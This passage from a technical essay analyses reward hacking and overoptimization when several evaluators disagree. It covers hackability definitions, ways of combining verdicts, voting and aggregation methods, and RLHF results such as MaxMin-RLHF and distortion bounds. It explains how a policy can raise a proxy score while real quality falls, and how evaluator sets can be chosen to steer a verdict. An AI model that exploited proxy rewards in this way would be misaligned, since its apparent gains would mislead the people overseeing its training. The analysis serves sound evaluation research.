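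More than one of these readings can apply to a single training run. After training on medical rubrics, a policy gave longer answers with more false claims. An evaluator who overlooked the false claims made a factual error, but one who didn't mind the extra length may have had a different, acceptable standard.

### When two standards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how much two standards must have in common to rule out conflict. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's average scores under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

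$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, the two are *unhackable*. Skalse and colleagues have a proxy and a true reward in mind, but the definition is symmetric, so it also applies to two reference evaluators when neither is the true one.

Their cleaning robot example is easy to adapt to two owners. One gives 1 point for each clean room, and the other gives 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, the owners never rank two plans in opposite orders. But if the second owner gives 3 for the kitchen, the first prefers a clean attic and bedroom to a clean kitchen alone (2 points against 1), while the second prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

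The milder difference also causes a conflict once the robot can act at random. With the kitchen worth 2 again, the robot scores 1 with the first owner and 2 with the second if it cleans only the kitchen. If it always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in five, it scores 1.2 with the first and 1.3 with the second.

This holds in general. Call a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they put all the policies in the same order. The proof is short if a policy may choose at random between two other policies, as a language model can by mixing two distributions over responses:

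1. Suppose two rewards are non-trivial and never conflict. They must share a best policy, because otherwise the favorite of one and the favorite of the other would be a conflicting pair. For the same reason they share a worst policy.
2. Consider mixtures that use the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy the rest of the time. Under both rewards, the average score rises in a straight line as $\lambda$ increases.
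3. Take any other policy $\pi$. By the first reward it ties with the mixture at some $\lambda_1$, and by the second it ties with the mixture at some $\lambda_2$.
4. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores above $\pi$ by one reward and below it by the other, which is a conflict. So they are equal for every policy, and both rewards order all policies by the same number.

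This is a stronger condition than agreement about individual responses. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt. One evaluator scores them 0, 0.4 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.7 and 1. They order every pair of responses the same way, so their agreement rate is 100%. Compare a policy that always gives the middle response with one that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The mixed policy averages 0.55 with both evaluators, while the other policy scores 0.4 with the first and 0.7 with the second, so the evaluators disagree about which policy is better.

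Suppose a laboratory builds a proxy that reproduces A's scores exactly. By A's standard, overoptimization is impossible. But unless B is trivial or orders every policy as A does, the same proxy is hackable by B's standard, so some change to the policy will raise the proxy score while lowering B's score. Skalse and colleagues show that such changes exist even among policies close to the proxy's maximum. Maximizing an error-free proxy for one reference can therefore count as hacking by another's standard.

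However, hackability means only that hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. Some conflicts are harmless because training is very unlikely to run into them. In their example, the conflict arises only if the agent solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that a weaker definition could ignore small losses or account for how likely training is to reach a given policy.

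Two rewards can also avoid conflict on a finite set of policies, such as the checkpoints of a training run. If the policies don't all behave alike, then for any reward there is a second, non-trivial reward that orders them differently without reversing any pair, by turning a strict preference into a tie or a tie into a strict preference. In the example with two curves, A and B order the policies at $d = 0$, 1 and 2 the same way, and conflict only when the developer adds $d = 3$. The theorem guarantees that conflicts exist somewhere among all possible policies, but the developer has to measure to find out whether a particular run reaches one.

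Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if maximizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the starting policy. On the two curves, the policy would fail this test past $d = 4$ according to A and past $d = 6$ according to B. Both points are beyond about $d = 3.2$ (n = 60,000), where Gao and colleagues stopped testing their formula. This definition moves the region where A and B disagree from $d = 2$–$3$ to $d = 4$–$6$, doubling its width.

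### Four definitions for a reference set

Let a reference set have $m$ evaluators, and let $O_j(d)$ be 1 if some smaller amount of optimization would have scored higher by evaluator $j$, and 0 otherwise. If evaluator $j$'s scores rise to a single peak at $d_j^*$ and then fall, $O_j(d) = 1$ exactly when $d > d_j^*$. There are four natural ways to extend the definition of overoptimization to the whole set:

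- **By all:** $O_j(d) = 1$ for every $j$, which means that $d > \max_j d_j^*$.
- **By at least one:** $O_j(d) = 1$ for some $j$, which means that $d > \min_j d_j^*$.
- **By a share $q$:** $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j O_j(d) \ge q$, for a threshold $q$ chosen in advance.
- **As an interval:** instead of a single verdict, report the *disputed interval* from $\min_j d_j^*$ to $\max_j d_j^*$.

For A and B, the disputed interval runs from 2 to 3, or from about 150 samples to about 22,000.

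| Definition | d below 2 | d between 2 and 3 | d above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By all | Not overoptimized | Not overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| By at least one | Not overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| By at least half | Not overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| By more than half | Not overoptimized | Not overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| Interval | Before the interval | Disputed | Past the interval |

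The choice of definition matters only inside the interval, where it determines the result. With only two evaluators, even the wording of the threshold matters there, because "at least half" gives the same result as "by at least one", and "more than half" gives the same result as "by all".

"By all" is the supervaluationist test for truth, and a claim that fails it isn't necessarily false. At $d = 2.5$ the references disagree about whether the policy is overoptimized, so neither the claim that it is nor the claim that it isn't passes the test. A developer who reports only that the policy "did not meet the definition" would be hiding A's verdict. In their work on rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues require their panel of three models to agree unanimously before confirming either a mistake or a success, so a credit on which the models split is confirmed as neither.

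"By at least one" corresponds to *subvaluationism*, a less popular theory on which a statement is true if it is true under at least one way of making it precise. At $d = 2.5$, it would be true that the policy is overoptimized and also true that it isn't. That may be tolerable in an alarm, whose purpose is to get someone to look at the responses, but it is confusing in a finding.

Half the evaluators put $d = 2.5$ past the turning point and half don't, but this doesn't make the policy there "half overoptimized". Shares don't behave like degrees of truth, for the reason Fine gives about the colored blob. The share of evaluators who accept a combined statement depends on which evaluators accept each part, and the separate shares don't contain that information. For example, no evaluator would accept that $d = 2.5$ is both past the turning point and not past it, although half accept each part.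 If one of the evaluators is mistaken about a fact, the share is at best a rough guide to the probability of overoptimization, and only if the evaluators err independently.

### How the verdicts change as evaluators join

Adding an evaluator can never move the latest turning point earlier or the earliest one later. It can therefore make "overoptimized by all" harder to satisfy and "overoptimized by at least one" easier, and the disputed interval between the two points cannot shrink. The share of evaluators whose turning point has passed can rise or fall.

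The effect can be large even when the new evaluators are no more extreme than the old ones. Suppose the turning points in a population of evaluators are spread evenly between $d = 1$ and $d = 4$, and a laboratory picks $m$ evaluators at random. On average, the earliest turning point in the sample is at $1 + 3/(m+1)$ and the latest is at $4 - 3/(m+1)$.

| Evaluators | Average earliest turning point | Average latest turning point | Average width of the disputed interval |
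|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.50 |

A laboratory with eleven evaluators would report an interval two and a half times as wide as the interval from a laboratory with two, even though the population and the policy are the same. Intervals from reference sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The point by which half the evaluators have turned instead settles near $d = 2.5$ as the number of evaluators grows.

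Because of measurement error, a rule that declares overoptimization when any evaluator shows a decline produces more false positives as evaluators are added. Suppose there are ten evaluators with independent errors, and each has a 5% chance of showing a decline that isn't real. The chance that at least one does so is 40%. A rule that requires all evaluators to show a decline will instead miss real ones. If each evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, all ten will detect it only 11% of the time. As the reference set grows, the first rule therefore needs a stricter statistical threshold for each evaluator, and the second needs a looser one.

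### Choosing evaluators to get a verdict

Each definition can be abused in a different way. Under "by all", a developer can avoid a verdict of overoptimization by including one lenient evaluator. The most extreme choice would be the proxy itself, or a near copy of it. Its scores keep rising as long as the optimization works, so nothing would ever count as overoptimized. The proxy clearly doesn't belong in the reference set, but it is harder to find a principled reason to exclude a reward model that shares the proxy's base model and training data.

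The "by at least one" definition gives the same power to a critic. An evaluator that penalizes any departure from the starting policy has its turning point at $d = 0$, so by its standard every trained policy is overoptimized. A developer can also abuse this definition by leaving out a strict evaluator. Without A, the remaining evaluators don't conflict, and the policy at $d = 2.5$ passes. An example from Kelly shows the problem with this maneuver. A question might be undisputed only because a tyrant has killed everyone who would have dissented, and their absence would be no evidence about the answer. Likewise, whatever A detected in the responses is still there after the developer removes A from the reference set.

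Someone can manipulate the share of evaluators that find overoptimization by adding near copies of one evaluator. Between $d = 2$ and $d = 3$, A finds the policy overoptimized and B does not, so the share is one half. Adding a close relative of B lowers it to a third, while adding a close relative of A raises it to two thirds. Elga qualifies the equal weight view in a related way, arguing that with many peers, it matters how independently they reached their conclusions. Someone can also choose the verdict by setting the threshold after seeing the shares. Guerdan and colleagues use a similar cutoff to decide when enough raters have called an item toxic, and describe its value as a policy determination.

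The interval is harder to turn into a false "yes" or "no", but a developer can still manipulate it by choosing which evaluators to include. Adding one very strict and one very lenient evaluator may place every checkpoint inside the interval, so that a policy most evaluators consider damaged is reported as "disputed". Dropping the evaluators at both ends makes the result look more precise than it is. Publishing each evaluator's name and turning point would expose both practices, and it takes only one more line than publishing the two ends.

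The upper end of the disputed interval also depends on how far the experiment went. An experimenter who stops at n = 1,000, or about $d = 2.4$, will see A's scores turn down while B's are still rising. The experimenter should report that the interval begins at 2 and extends beyond 2.4. Ending it at 2.4 would wrongly imply that B's scores peak there.

A good defense against all of these is to fix the reference set and the rule before anyone sees the curves. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, along with details such as the number of independent runs. When there are several evaluators, the choice of which to include matters as much as the rule. A laboratory that leaves out an equally trusted evaluator should give a reason that would have been acceptable before the results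 came in.

Some evaluators will still be borderline members, and a laboratory can calculate the verdict with and without them. If a doubtful third evaluator has a turning point at $d = 2.4$, the interval for A and B does not change. If the turning point is at $d = 3.6$, the interval grows to 2–3.6, and a policy at $d = 3.3$ that was overoptimized according to both A and B becomes disputed.

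## Combining several references into one standard

A laboratory could avoid choosing among these definitions by merging its references into a single score and applying the ordinary definition to that score. The merged score would have its own turning point, and every policy would fall on one side of it or the other. But different ways of merging the references put the turning point in different places.

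### Averages and worst cases

In the running example, A's score is $d(1.0-0.25d)$ and B's is $d(0.9-0.15d)$. Their average is $d(0.95-0.20d)$, which peaks at $d = 2.375$. By this standard, the policy at $d = 2.5$ is slightly overoptimized. Doubling B's scores moves the peak to about 2.55, and the same policy is no longer overoptimized, although B still ranks every policy as before. Multiplying B's scores by $k$ puts the peak of the average at

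$$d^*(k) = \frac{1.0+0.9k}{0.5+0.3k}.$$

As $k$ grows from zero, the turning point moves from 2 toward 3, so any point inside the disputed interval is the turning point for some weighting. No weighting can move it outside the interval, because both scores rise before 2 and fall after 3. The weights therefore affect whether the average rises or falls only where A and B disagree.

A more cautious rule gives each policy the lower of its two scores. B's score is lower up to $d = 1$ and A's is lower after that, so the lower score peaks at $d = 2$. This rule can be even more sensitive to units than the average. Halving B's scores keeps them lower until about $d = 3.1$, which moves the peak to $d = 3$. As with ensembles of reward models, taking the lower score also makes the result depend on each scale's zero point. Measuring both scores as changes from the starting policy fixes the zero point but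 not the unit.

### What gives scores a common scale

Two scores have a common scale if they measure the same quantity in the same unit. For example, two panels might each estimate how many patients in a hundred would come to harm by following a model's advice. If their estimates differ, at least one is mistaken, and averaging them is sensible, as it is with two weather forecasts. A developer can also create a common scale by deciding how much of A's score to give up for one point of B's. The developer should defend that choice as a judgment about how much different people's concerns count.

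Statistical normalization doesn't replace that decision. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a variance of 1. Doing this for each evaluator would give one who finds all the responses about equally good the same influence as one who finds some of them dangerous. Dividing A's and B's scores by their own maximums puts the peak of the average at about 2.31, which differs from the earlier answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) mentions a similar convention, in which every voter's scores run from 0 to 1. That convention is useful for proving theorems, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

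Reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula might seem to have a natural unit, because a gap of one always means a 73% chance of being chosen. However, that unit measures how predictable choices are. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe models that give each annotator a reliability $b$, so that the chance of choosing $y_0$ over $y_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b\,[r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)]\big)}.$$

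Only the product of $b$ and the reward gap affects the prediction, so someone who cares a lot but chooses erratically can produce the same comparisons as someone who cares little but chooses consistently. If A and B differ in taste, and there is no accepted way to trade one's preferences against the other's, their scores don't provide a common scale.

### Voting on checkpoints

Voting uses only rankings, so units don't matter. Suppose three references rank the base, middle and final checkpoints of a training run.

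| Reference | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Middle | Final | Base |
| Second | Final | Base | Middle |
| Third | Base | Middle | Final |

Two of the three evaluators prefer the middle checkpoint to the final one, two prefer the final to the base, and two prefer the base to the middle. Whichever checkpoint the developer releases, a majority prefers another. By majority vote, the policy got worse in each half of training but better over the whole run.

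Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule solves this problem in general. When there are three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking places it higher; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two; and no single voter always gets their way. Amartya Sen later showed that using numerical scores instead of rankings doesn't help unless the scores of different voters are comparable.

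The *Borda count*, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, violates the condition about pairs. A prefers $d = 2$ to $d = 3$ and B prefers the reverse, so the two checkpoints tie if there are no others. If the developer also saved a checkpoint at $d = 1.5$, A ranks them 2, 1.5, 3 and B ranks them 3, 2, 1.5, so $d = 2$ wins three points to two. If the extra checkpoint was at $d = 3.5$ instead, $d = 3$ wins three points to two, even though each evaluator still ranks 2 and 3 in the same order.

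### When a majority can agree on a turning point

Voting works much better when the options lie along a line and every voter's score rises to one peak and then falls. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that in this case the option at the median peak beats every other option in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies to voting rules that must handle every possible set of rankings.

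Suppose a third reference, C, has the curve $d(1.0-0.2d)$, which peaks at $d = 2.5$.

| d | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1.00** | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.31 | **1.25** |
| 3 | 0.75 | **1.35** | 1.20 |

The median peak is 2.5. B and C both vote for 2.5 over any smaller amount of optimization, because their scores are still rising there, and A and C vote for it over any larger amount. Doubling B's scores changes none of these votes. The result also matches defining a policy as overoptimized when more than half the references have passed their turning points. With only A and B, any two policies between 2 and 3 tie at one vote each, so voting doesn't narrow the disputed interval.

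The median is also hard to manipulate by exaggeration. If A pretended to prefer no optimization, the median peak would still be 2.5, but the average of the three peaks would drop from 2.5 to about 1.8. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Kleine Buening and colleagues' Median-of-MLEs method, which uses a median to limit what labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences.

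However, Black's condition can fail. In the voting cycle, the second reference ranks the middle checkpoint last, so the score it gives falls and then recovers. Khalaf and colleagues found that true reward can also fall and then recover under best-of-n, and measurement noise can produce the same pattern. Black's result also requires the policies to be ordered along a single line. Policies from five different training methods usually have no natural order, unlike checkpoints from one run.

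### Estimating a hidden true verdict

If the references disagree because some make more mistakes than others, a weighted vote should do better than an equal one, but the weights are hard to find without an answer key. Dawid and Skene proposed the classic method in 1979. They wanted to estimate patients' "true response", as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) puts it, from several recorded answers. Like the latent class analysis used in medicine, their method assumes that every item has one true label and that raters make independent errors.

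The procedure alternates between two steps. It first estimates the true labels from the votes, and then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their votes with those labels. For pair $i$, the probability that the true verdict is $t$ is proportional to

$$p_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where $p_t$ is how common verdict $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s verdict, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the chance that rater $j$ gives verdict $y$ when the truth is $t$. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

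Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. Three of five raters always prefer the more concise response, two always prefer the more detailed one, and the two standards pick the same winner on 70% of pairs. The procedure starts from the majority vote, so it treats the concise standard as the truth and estimates that the first three raters are always right and the other two are right 70% of the time. The next round changes nothing, because the first three now count as infallible. On pairs where the standards conflict, the procedure assigns 100% probability to the concise response being better, whereas a simple vote count would at least have recorded the 3–2 split. If the laboratory replaced one of the first three raters with someone who prefers detail, the procedure would treat the detailed standard as the truth instead.

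Real data show a similar effect. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The resulting labels were much further from the full distribution of raters' verdicts than simple vote counts were. The paper doesn't describe this as a failure, since the method is designed to recover a single answer, and it doesn't present the vote counts as objectively correct.

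Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which Huang and colleagues tested on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, applies the same procedure to language-model training. It estimates whether each pair has a true winner or is a tie, drops the ties, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The share of ties rose from 12% under equal voting to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. When the team added the method to a standard way of training directly on preferences, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the study's other comparisons favored the method.

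Dropping the estimated ties harms minority standards less than declaring a winner would, because training then pushes in neither direction on those pairs. The weighting has less effect than it seems to, since under the published formula a pair that splits reliable annotators evenly still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues say the latent preference is not meant to force one objectively correct answer, but the benchmark gains can't test whether it suppresses a minority standard, because each benchmark has a single AI judge.

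Reliability estimates are easier to trust when evidence other than the votes supports them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses only AI judges' comparisons to estimate how reliable each judge is. The estimates correlated strongly with independent measures of the judges' performance, and weighting the judges by these estimates worked better than plain averaging. Where no such check exists, another option is to drop the assumption of a single correct answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, describes a 2025 method called NUTMEG that estimates a separate label for each demographic group. It can preserve disagreement between groups, but not within a group.

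### What ordinary reward training does

A laboratory that fits one reward model to comparisons from several evaluators is merging their preferences by some rule, even if it never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to comparisons from a mixed population ranks responses by Borda count, provided that the data cover all pairs equally. At the best fit, each response's total predicted wins against all opponents match its total wins in the data. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the rewards rank responses by win rate, as Borda count does.

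Suppose 60% of people rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the medium one 70% and the long one 20%. The reward model therefore ranks the medium answer first, although 60% of people prefer the short one. Without the long answer in the dataset, the short one would rank first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency toward compromise may be one reason chatbots feel like a "safe average". The result shouldn't depend on which other answers were in the dataset, even if the developer wants a compromise.

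The Borda count also ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, yet responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they also proved that the fitted rewards rank responses by average benefit if individual differences act like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every response. Ordinary training is therefore a reasonable way to combine judgments from noisy evaluators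 who share a standard.

They tested the method on two clearly different standards. Half of Anthropic's comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both halves together, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Training labels | Score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
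|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Low end of a predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and the team used a point near the bottom of that range. This works like a worst-case rule and doesn't require anyone to record which standard each label came from. It roughly halved the error on jailbreaks but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

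Reward training can contradict a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that, when rewards are a weighted sum of a response's features, the best-fitting reward can rank one response below another even if everyone prefers the first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the ordinary fit. A reward model trained on A's and B's pooled comparisons might therefore reverse a preference they share, which averaging their scores can never do.

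### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-case rule to training. Their method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one policy to maximize the lowest group's reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_u J_u(\pi),$$

where $J_u(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward for group $u$. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy applies as usual.

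The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied each group's share of the training data to show why a single reward model is inadequate.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the model no better than guessing for the minority. Policies trained on the 10:1 mixture beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's preferences and 45% by the minority's. The worst-case policy beat it 57.5% of the time by the majority's preferences and 60% by the minority's. It also had the best minority win rate in the other two pairs of groups. Each evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points and many of the individual differences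 could be due to chance.

The worst-case rule also has the problem of units, since a group whose reward model happens to produce low numbers will control the training. A group that dislikes everything will control it too, even if no policy can do much for that group. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-case objective is equivalent to a weighted average with the least favorable weights. For A and B, all the weight is on A at the worst-case peak, so the rule effectively makes A the gold standard.

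### How much benefit comparisons can lose

Suppose benefits to different people do have a common scale, and the developer wants the highest average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far short a method can fall if it uses only comparisons. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average its policy delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best policy would deliver twice the average benefit. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in benefit multiplied by a constant $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 5$, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

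If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\gamma = 5$. The proof relies on populations in which the comparisons reveal nothing. For example, suppose a fifth of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. The special response averages 0.20 and the others average 0.08. Yet every response wins about half its comparisons, because the minority's strong preference moves the win rate only as much as the majority's many weak ones. No amount of data of this kind identifies the special response.

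*Nash learning from human feedback* does reach the lower bound, by looking for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In the voting cycle, that policy would use each of the three checkpoints a third of the time, and it would tie with each of them. This resolves the cycle for a developer who needs something to release, but it doesn't identify a best checkpoint.

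Ordinary RLHF does worse. Without a limit on KL distance, it amounts to the Borda count, whose distortion is at least about $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) later proved an upper bound of exactly twice the optimal distortion, or about 5.1 at $\gamma = 5$. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\gamma$ when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever produce. The fitted rewards are then least accurate for the responses the policy must choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting policy. These results are worst cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists a later reply whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

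Training can raise the average rating and still leave some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, learned a policy for serving coffee, and evaluated it on the ratings of people left out of training, both overall and within six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Nash learning with one policy for everyone improved on random serving by the merged standard, the average rating, but lowered the average within several of the groups whose ratings had been merged. In the worst-served group, its distortion (higher is worse) averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for random serving.

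A policy that took group membership into account reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues proved that their method matches the best possible population-wide guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The method requires a system that has some information about its users and can give them different answers, so it doesn't help with a policy that must treat everyone alike.

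### The case for merging and its limits

The practical argument for merging is strong because a training algorithm needs one number for each response and a developer usually releases one policy. A developer who doesn't choose a merging rule gets the Borda count by default, because the reward model's loss function implements it. Merging also removes noise, as ensembles of reward models do. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models ranked each other's answers, and combined rankings matched human rankings better than individual models' rankings did. The best method was to choose the ranking that reversed the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences.

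Evaluation doesn't need a single number the way training does. Once a merged score is used for training, it becomes the proxy, and a rise in it is no evidence that the policy improved. The separate references can still serve as checks if the laboratory keeps them alongside the merged score.

Some differences also have no sensible midpoint. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be reasonable answers. A single reward would teach a policy to favor one year, when a better response might explain both.

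If a laboratory does merge its references, it can report how much the verdict depends on the weights. Under the average of A and B, the policy at $d = 2.5$ is overoptimized if the multiplier on B's scores is below about 1.67, and not overoptimized if it is above that. Someone who thinks B deserves twice the weight can then see, without rerunning the experiment, that they should reject the laboratory's conclusion.
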